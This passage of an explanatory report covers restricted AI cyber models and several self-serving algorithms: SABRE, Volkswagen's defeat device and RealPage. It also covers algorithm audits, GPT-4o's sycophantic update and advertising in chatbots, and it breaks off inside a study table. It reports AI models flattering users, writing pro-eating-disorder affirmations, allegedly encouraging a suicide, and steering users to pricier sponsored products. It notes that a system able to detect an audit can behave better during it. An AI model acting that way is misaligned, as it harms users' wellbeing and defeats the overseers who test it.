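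OpenAI has done something similar. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. The trade publication CyberScoop reports that the US government also wants early access, and that the June executive order on voluntary testing came hours after Anthropic announced its expansion.

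### What favours attackers or defenders

Whether a shared ability helps attackers or defenders more depends on much besides the model. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) list six factors in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*: what a system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the social and political conditions of its use. They regard AI as broadly neutral between attack and defence, but they expect attackers to have an advantage in practice because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They add that tight control of access can limit both attack and defence, however capable the model is.

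Glasswing's early results support the point about coordination. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), gives figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects up to 22 May. The table shows the figures for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
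| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to see findings straight away.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic points out that maintainers normally have 90 days and that it may have missed some unannounced repairs, but it admits that the maintainers were overloaded. Some asked it to slow down. The company puts the average repair time at two weeks, which presumably counts only flaws already repaired. If so, the eventual average will be longer.

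Companies that own their code fixed flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Customers of an Anthropic scanning product patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Having staff to fix the flaws seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

Corsi and colleagues don't list the capacity to repair flaws as a separate factor. It would have to go under social and political conditions, which they divide into geopolitical stability and regulation. Based on the evidence from Glasswing, the capacity to repair flaws should be a separate factor, and it was probably the most important one in 2026.

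A patch also protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can endanger everyone else because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned public notices of known flaws into working exploits without human help, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Installing patches late becomes more dangerous as maintainers publish them faster, so a company that updates its machines twice a year could be worse off after Glasswing than before it.

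Making flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders, though perhaps not equally over time. Attackers have the advantage while flaws are plentiful, because an attacker may need only one and a defender has to remove them all. But a program has a limited number of flaws, and the curl result, in which one of the strongest models in the world found almost nothing, may show what happens when people keep looking. If other well-maintained software is like curl, Carlini and colleagues are right to be optimistic about the long run. Curl is only one program, though, and the model could have missed flaws.

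Defenders keep their head start only until attackers have similar models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating three months later, although the two companies use different scales. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, matter most because no provider can suspend their users or keep the safeguards in place. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and exploiting it is harder still. Open models may therefore have been well behind Mythos Preview in the ability that worried Anthropic most.

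### The dispute over restricted release

Supporters of restricted release say it gives defenders time to fix flaws. The large software companies seem to have used that time well, and volunteer projects much less so. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing found more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. However, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

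The shortage of people to fix flaws is probably the best argument for restricting access to the model. If maintainers could not keep up with the reports they already had, giving the model to thousands more people would have produced more reports but few extra fixes, and made attacks easier. But this applies mainly to volunteer projects. A medium-sized company with its own programmers could have fixed its own code, but it had to wait for access that Microsoft and Apple already had.

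Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a departure from how companies had released their best models. It gave Anthropic a good deal of power to decide who could use the model. The June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Anthropic says it chose partners whose software many others depend on. It estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so repairing their software protects many people who never had access to the model. That is a good reason to start with the largest suppliers, but it does not settle who should choose them. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry,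 might eventually take over such work.

The launch support, $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations, also went mostly to finding flaws, but the shortage turned out to be in the capacity to fix them. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support towards fixing flaws and distributing patches.

Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was something "fishy" about Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that the company wanted the public's trust without showing the details. The published figures do leave questions. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but by May they had confirmed only 62% of the flaws it rated high or critical as both real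 and that severe. Outsiders can't check whether the samples differed, although they may have.

Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April. But as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, a fingerprint doesn't prove what a file contains. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, since both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

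Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, so Anthropic did not invent the danger. Its motive is still uncertain, because restricting the release was both cautious and good publicity. The company gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, a real cost. But it had also admitted that neither it nor any other company had safeguards strong enough for a general release, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have held the model back too.

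### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Anthropic published its first cryptographic findings openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that Anthropic researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The other targeted a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

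The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours, but that the AES result was harder to verify. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also wrote that the timing could hardly be better. The industry is replacing older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and is still considering several candidates.

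In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had led each of them, independently, to flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

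The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Officials then made the first public announcement. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), credited unnamed American companies with the discoveries and saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the flaws "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may concern different periods, since a weakness can be serious before it can be exploited.

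Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They publicly advise moving to post-quantum cryptography quickly, and have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic "apocalypse" was imminent, despite the call for haste.

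Secrecy is harder to maintain here than in Glasswing. A program usually has a maintainer who can repair a flaw, and the finder can publish the details a few months later. Nobody can patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics this way, so everyone who uses the algorithm may have to replace it, which could take years. Meanwhile, cryptographers whom the companies and governments have not briefed cannot test the claim as they could test the attack on HAWK, and a bank cannot tell which systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief complains that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

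The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. But if two companies separately found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third could probably do the same, so the weaknesses may not stay secret until everyone has switched.

The US government, too, could use the flaws for both defense and spying, because the NSA protects American networks and also intercepts foreign communications. The companies mention no limits on what officials may do with the flaws.

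## Earlier algorithms built to favour their owners

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, often listed the company's own flights above better ones. American's president told Congress why, whereas outsiders can only infer why Anthropic restricted its strongest model. SABRE is one of the best-documented cases of self-interested design, and its workings are easy to follow because it involved no machine learning.

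### How SABRE ranked flights

Airline clerks used to track seats with push-pins on charts, and a booking could take up to three hours. In 1951 American Airlines began working with IBM on a computer system that cut this to a few minutes (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, 2014). From 1976 United, American and TWA put terminals for their systems in travel agents' offices. The systems also listed other airlines' flights, since an agent would have little use for one that covered a single airline. American therefore controlled what many agents saw of its competitors.

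The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, explained how much this mattered when it proposed new rules in the Federal Register (1984). Agents' share of domestic ticket sales had risen from 38% in 1977 to at least 60% in 1982. Agencies with SABRE brought in 43% of all agents' domestic airline revenue, and those with United's system, Apollo, another 27%. In Dallas–Fort Worth, SABRE's share was 88%.

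The simplest way to bias a list of flights was a time penalty. The Seventh Circuit appeals court ruling in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) gives the example of a hypothetical customer who wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United an identical one at 12:25. If United's system adds 30 minutes to competitors' departure times when it sorts the list, Frontier's flight counts as leaving at 12:30 and drops below United's, though the screen still shows the true times.

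Connecting flights gave an owner more scope to favour itself. The software first selected a limited number of airports where passengers could change planes, then dropped some of the flights through them. A rival that used a different airport could be left out of the display. An owner could also choose criteria, such as nonstop service, that looked neutral but suited its own timetable. It could also give better positions to airlines that paid to become "co-hosts".

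This worked because of how travel agents used the screen, which held only eight flights and required them to press a button to see more. American's employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight even when it was not the best match, and they called exploiting this habit "screen science". The Seventh Circuit thought a moderately alert agent would not be fooled about departure times, but many customers didn't much mind when they left, so the agent had little reason to keep looking.

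A few extra passengers were worth a lot, because a flight costs almost as much to run empty as full. Airlines' internal analyses often treated 80% of the added revenue as profit before tax. American's estimates of the revenue it gained from having SABRE in agents' offices ranged from $78.5 million to $150 million for 1980. Only part of that revenue came from the display, because agents also felt some loyalty to the airline whose system they used, and each system had more reliable seat information for its owner's flights. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) grew out of an antitrust suit by Continental Airlines against American and United, in which the size of the display's own effect mattered.

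### A constructed example

The figures in this example are invented. A customer asks to leave at 10:00. The system scores each flight by adding its length to the time between 10:00 and its departure, both in minutes, and lists the lowest score first. The last column adds a 30-minute penalty to every flight except the owner's.

| Flight | Departs | Length | Fare | Score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
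| Rival A | 10:10 | 130 min | $120 | 140 | 170 |
| Rival B | 9:40 | 135 min | $130 | 155 | 185 |
| Owner | 10:25 | 140 min | $150 | 165 | 165 |

The penalty moves the owner's flight from last place to first, even though it is the slowest, the most expensive and the furthest from the requested time. An agent who books the first flight listed now sells the owner's flight instead of Rival A's, so the customer pays $30 more, leaves 15 minutes later and spends 10 minutes longer in the air.

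Suppose 1,000 customers make this request on various days, and agents book the first line 60% of the time, the second 25% and the third 15%. The penalty raises the owner's bookings from 150 to 600 and its revenue by $67,500. The rivals lose $55,000 of that revenue, and customers pay the other $12,500 in higher fares.

The Board roughly estimated the system owners' extra revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and the loss to consumers at probably tens of millions. Each passenger lost little and was unlikely to notice, but a small airline could lose its whole profit on a route.

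### How the bias came to light

Travel agents and competitors noticed some of the bias, because the first flight SABRE listed was often an American Airlines flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. They complained to Congress, and at its request the Board and the Justice Department began investigating in 1982. In 1983 an association of travel agents, a group of 11 airlines and Continental each petitioned the Board for rules.

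The Board ordered the owners to hand over information about their systems, because a few odd-looking lists of flights would have been weak evidence of bias. Flights differ in many ways, and an owner could usually name some criterion that favoured its own. The internal documents were much stronger evidence. Studies commissioned by United had found that agents tolerated bias and did not work to defeat it, and had recommended more bias in a subtler form. In August 1981 United began a project called Parametric Merchandising, which was to keep varying the bias by route and competitor so that agents would find it harder to detect. American had increased its own bias several times in ways that minimised detection.

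The owners encouraged travel agents to believe that the displays were objective and listed the best flights first. Given the documents, they could hardly deny foreseeing that the displays would mislead people.

The files also showed how strongly smaller airlines feared the owners. Air Florida apparently agreed to notify United before entering any new market, and Jet America apparently promised United that it would not be a "low cost" airline. Passengers may therefore have lost more because fares didn't fall than because agents misbooked flights.

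### American's defence and the 1984 rules

Robert Crandall, American's president, did not deny the bias. Sandvig and colleagues, citing a later history of the industry, report that he told Congress the preferential display and the resulting market share were the "competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system. They call this "Crandall's complaint", the question of why anyone would build and run an expensive algorithm without being able to bias it in their own favour.

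The complaint has some merit. American said it had invested $160 million in SABRE. The airlines had charged agents low prices and at first listed competitors for free, expecting to recover the cost through extra ticket sales. People generally accept that an airline's ticket office will recommend its own flights.

Passengers know that an airline's ticket office works for the airline, but they took travel agents to be neutral. Neither the agents nor the airlines told them that the lists were biased. Rival airlines could not easily leave SABRE, because an airline missing from it would have been hard to book through most agents in Dallas. Long contracts with heavy charges for leaving early discouraged agents from switching systems. The Board argued that bias could not have lasted in a competitive market, because agents and their customers would have preferred unbiased lists.

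The Board issued its final rules in July 1984, and they took effect in November. They prohibited owners from using an airline's identity to rank flights and from charging airlines different prices for the same listing. Owners also had to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used and how they weighted each one. United challenged the rules in court, but the Seventh Circuit upheld them (Federal Register, 2004).

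The systems still cost money to run after the bias was removed. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that American and United each moved to a uniform booking fee, which raised the price more than fivefold for some airlines and lowered it for others. Competitors called the new fees an abuse of market power, while the owners said their profits were a fair return on risky investments. American told the Senate that SABRE earned 18.8% a year. Consultants for its rivals put the figure at 65.7%, partly because they counted the extra ticket sales that SABRE brought American. The GAO agreed that those sales belonged in the calculation but thought nobody had measured them reliably.

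The ban also allowed criteria that only appeared neutral. The Board had foreseen that an owner might choose connecting airports by size, a rule that would apply equally to everyone but could hide a competitor building a hub at a smaller airport. In the 1990s, critics similarly complained that a change in how Apollo displayed single-plane flights helped United, one of Apollo's principal owners (Federal Register, 1997).

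The best evidence that airlines' ownership of reservation systems led to bias against rival airlines comes from the other products those systems listed. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (1996) notes that the systems' treatment of hotels and car-rental firms had not led to claims of anticompetitive conduct. The airlines that owned the systems had no comparable reason to disadvantage a hotel.

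In 2004 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, ended the special rules, though the ban on display bias stayed in force for a six-month transition. The department kept its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In a later letter, it warned reservation systems and online travel agencies to display airlines' information without bias.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

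SABRE's bias affected ordinary use, so a patient travel agent could find it. Volkswagen's diesel software fully applied emissions controls only when a regulator was likely to be testing the car.

US regulators tested cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. The cars' software recognised the test from signals such as steering position, speed, running time and air pressure, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road it ran them less, and according to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

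The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions with portable equipment during normal driving rather than in a laboratory. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagens far above the limit and a BMW generally within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the following year's diesels without an explanation.

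In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Its engineers had not managed to build a diesel that would meet the American emissions limit and still attract enough buyers. They deceived the regulator to sell the cars, and accepted the pollution as a consequence rather than seeking it.

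### RealPage and the pooling of rent data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. Their complaint concerned competing landlords who all supplied private data to the software.

According to the complaint, landlords gave RealPage details of their actual rents, lease terms and occupancy, and the software used competitors' data to recommend a price for each apartment. A landlord who sets rents on her own risks losing tenants to a cheaper building nearby. That risk is smaller if her software has data on what nearby landlords really charge and those landlords get recommendations from the same software. Each can then hold out for a higher rent without speaking to the others.

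The government also pointed to features that made landlords more likely to follow the recommendations, such as automatic acceptance and advisers who followed up when a landlord deviated from them. It quoted a landlord who called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing". The government separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, saying that its store of data made it hard for competitors to catch up.

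RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that it recommended reductions as well as increases, and that a shortage of housing was the main reason for high rents. The shortage probably is the main reason in the country as a whole, since most rental homes were never priced with the software. But the software could still have raised rents in neighbourhoods where many large buildings used it.

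RealPage and the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to redesign features that limited rent reductions, accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against landlords. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. At the time, the settlement still needed a federal court's approval after a period of public comment.

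### Why the law treated them differently

Each company was liable, or exposed to a lawsuit, because it had a particular duty to somebody else. It is not generally an offence to make software that serves its owner, just as a supermarket may put its own brand at eye level.

The airline systems fell under a statute that prohibited "unfair or deceptive practices or unfair methods of competition" in air transport. It let the Board act against practices that might grow into antitrust violations, without first proving a violation. This was useful because the Justice Department had concluded that the systems' owners were weakening competition but had not sued them. Volkswagen committed fraud because it obtained approval through false statements, which would have been fraud even if it had had no competitors. The main claim against RealPage rested on the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain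 trade, because landlords who should have competed had allegedly shared information through RealPage, their common supplier.

The remedies differed accordingly. The Board regulated the airlines' displays, the courts punished Volkswagen, and the RealPage settlement restricts the flow of data.

### Questions for an analyst

Five questions help to separate such cases. The RealPage column follows the government's allegations.

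| Question | SABRE | Volkswagen | RealPage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | American and its paying co-hosts | Volkswagen | Landlords, and RealPage through its fees |
| Who loses? | Rival airlines and passengers | The public, buyers and honest carmakers | Tenants |
| Did the company disclose the preference? | Not to passengers | No | To landlords, as a selling point |
| Did someone write it in, or did the system learn it? | Written in | Written in | Some of each |
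| What proves it? | Internal documents and the president's testimony | Road tests and a confession | Internal documents and product design |

Disclosure helps only if it reaches the person who bears the loss. RealPage's customers knew that its software used pooled data, and many bought it for that reason, but this did not help tenants who had never heard of the company. Crandall's frank testimony to Congress likewise came too late to help passengers who had already flown.

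Investigators can infer more about intent from software when a preference was written in than when it was learned. Somebody had to put a 30-minute penalty there. But a company could also train a ranking system to maximise its revenue, and the system might learn to favour the company's products without anyone having written such a rule. An investigator would need to know what the company rewarded during training, what it saw in the results and whether it kept the system running. Advertising in chatbots raises the same problem.

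*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, used the airline systems as an example and offered an influential way to sort such problems. It calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and distinguishes three origins:

- Preexisting bias comes from people or institutions, whether or not they intend it.
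- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. A small screen, for instance, forces some flights onto a later page.
- Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their circumstances are no longer those the designers had in mind.

This is useful for finding the cause of a bias, but it gives little information about motive. A penalty that an airline adds for profit and a prejudice that a programmer has never noticed would both count as preexisting bias, so an analyst also has to ask who gains from it.

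### Audits as evidence

Few investigators can order a company to hand over its documents. Sandvig and colleagues proposed that outsiders adapt the audit study, a method that American government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical version, researchers send employers matching applications under names that suggest different races and compare the replies. The paper describes five ways to do something similar with an algorithm:

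- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask people what the system showed them.
- In a scraping audit, they send it many automated requests and record the results.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as different kinds of user.
- In a crowdsourced audit, hired or volunteer testers use it and report back.

Reading the code is the most direct method but often not the most informative. A modern ranking depends on personal data as well as on its formula. Engineers who had the published part of Reddit's ranking code also disagreed publicly about what it did. User surveys are limited by respondents' poor memory and by unrepresentative samples. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing the most promising method, because it can recruit enough testers and because real people are unlikely to break rules against automated use.

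They also describe a case that closely resembles SABRE. In 2010 the researcher Benjamin Edelman reported that Google placed its own health service first for health-related searches, apparently through a fixed rule, although the company had said it used none. Google later changed the results. A person looking up a symptom might have been just as happy with Google's page as with another, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a ranking is fair. The ranking mainly hurt competing websites, as SABRE had mainly hurt competing airlines.

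Audits have since become a field of their own. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reviews 62 of them. In a survey also titled *Auditing Algorithms*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) warn that the content under study keeps changing and soon disappears. An auditor who records a suspicious ranking on Monday may be unable to reproduce it on Friday, even if the company hasn't hidden it.

An audit can show what a system does without showing why. Engineers at West Virginia University showed that Volkswagen's cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but the company could still blame technical faults for more than a year. Their test worked because the software did not recognise normal driving as a test. A system that can detect an audit can behave better during it, so an audit needs to resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

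Researchers who test an algorithm by posing as ordinary users may need false accounts, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues feared that using such accounts, or even simple scraping, could expose researchers to prosecution under America's computer-crime law. A federal court eased that fear in 2020 by ruling that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law, but a company can still close the accounts of anyone it catches.

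## Chatbots tuned for approval and advertising revenue

SABRE favoured American Airlines because someone wrote that preference into its software. A chatbot can come to serve its provider at the user's expense without such a rule, if its training rewards pleasing answers over helpful ones. A provider can also sell advertising space in the conversation. OpenAI has done both with ChatGPT, though it says the first was unintentional.

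### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, then about 500 million people a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

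The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which OpenAI gives the model a request, has it write several answers and scores each one. It then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

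A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so the ratings are informative. But people also press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them, and this can change a model's behaviour. As an example with invented figures, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the total score is a weighted average of a main quality score and users' approval.

| Answer | Main score | Approval | Total, approval weighted 25% | Total, approval weighted 40% |
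|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.720 |

Training pushes the model towards candour at the lower weight and towards flattery at the higher one, although nobody at the company has decided that the model should flatter anyone.

OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, but its explanation has this form. It believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

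### The tests and the testers

OpenAI tested the update before release. Automatic tests of its ability and behaviour generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass them.

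None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not made their research on related problems part of the release process.

The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favourable figures over the staff's impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

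By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

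### Motive and inference

OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, and parts of it are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe. It establishes that the company added the signal, that testers had doubts and that managers overruled them because users liked the model. OpenAI does not explain why users' approval mattered so much, and its account contains no statement of motive comparable to the testimony of American Airlines' president about SABRE.

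One possible reason is that OpenAI took approval as a sign that the model was helping people. Another is that people who like a chatbot use it more, which helps a company that is trying to grow. The A/B test is consistent with both, since it measured usage patterns as well as ratings. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that users in such tests had been more likely to return to the new version daily. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT had circulated a memo that October with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI was pursuing growth in October, but weaker evidence about a decision made six months earlier.

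The quick withdrawal counts against the idea that OpenAI planned to profit from flattery. However, users were publicly ridiculing the model by then, so keeping it would also have been bad for business.

OpenAI knew that GPT-4o could become sycophantic but did not measure whether the update made it more so, which looks more like carelessness than acceptance of a known harm. The company can't give that explanation for any later model, because it has foreseen the risk since May 2025, when it wrote that many people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that approval signals can favour agreeable answers.

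### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Several families have asked American courts to decide what chatbot companies foresaw. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans over months of conversation, and that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence and had cut safety testing short to release the model sooner. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the case concerns GPT-4o's design more generally.

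OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It argued that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The same month, seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California made similar claims about GPT-4o. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle lawsuits that families had brought over harm to teenagers, ending those cases without a finding about who knew what.

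In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. In 2026 it opened a further investigation under its power over unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

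The Civil Aeronautics Board ordered SABRE's owners to hand over their files and used them to establish what the owners had intended. The FTC can do the same with companies whose motives outsiders have so far had to guess, though a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

### How advertising reached chatbots

Microsoft had put ads into Bing Chat by March 2023, according to a TechCrunch report listed in *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024). Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in May 2025. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see in its other apps, so it can make money from those conversations without putting ads in the chat.

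OpenAI turned to advertising later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described advertising as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. In December 2025 the company postponed its advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced the plans six weeks later, and Altman cited the cost of running AI systems for people who prefer not to pay.

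OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ads appear to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a plan that cost $8 a month at its American launch. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day. By October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

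OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's promises:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are separate from the answers and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust before revenue.

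During the test it also kept ads away from accounts it believed to belong to minors, and from topics such as health and politics.

The promise about answers has a technical basis. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation so that the company can run an auction among advertisers. Both steps happen separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising service does not delay the answer, according to *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026).

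Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that they know of one audit of live chatbot ads. It found that ChatGPT showed ads below the answer and separate from its text.

This arrangement makes it hard for an advertiser to buy a sentence in a particular answer, but it does less to prevent the company itself from influencing answers. Most advertisers in ChatGPT pay when a user clicks or an ad achieves some other result, so OpenAI earns more from conversations that lead towards a purchase. It could train the answering model in ways that produce more of these conversations without ever showing the model an ad. There is no sign that it has done so, but an auditor who checked only where the ads appear would not detect it.

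Ads can also reach chatbots through external tools, which they increasingly use for tasks such as searching a shop's catalogue. A tool's operator can put paid items among the results. Pouryousef and colleagues tested tools behind more than 100,000 public addresses and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of them, but just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected were explicitly labelled. Because the chatbot uses the tool's results to write its answer, the user may receive a paid recommendation that is not marked as one.

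### When the model knows who the sponsor is

A travel site or shop that builds its own chatbot may mix ads into the answers, and the cheapest way to do this is to tell the model which companies pay commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models from seven families respond to this information.

In most of their tests, a model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site. The researchers named several airlines as sponsors in its instructions and suggested, but did not require, that it favour them. A user then asked for a flight, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as a comparable alternative. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and level of reasoning, and chose the sponsors at random each time so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the results. They also ran separate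 tests on homework and loans. The table shows the seven conflicts they studied.

| Situation | Response that favours the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, the sponsored one dearer | Recommend the sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
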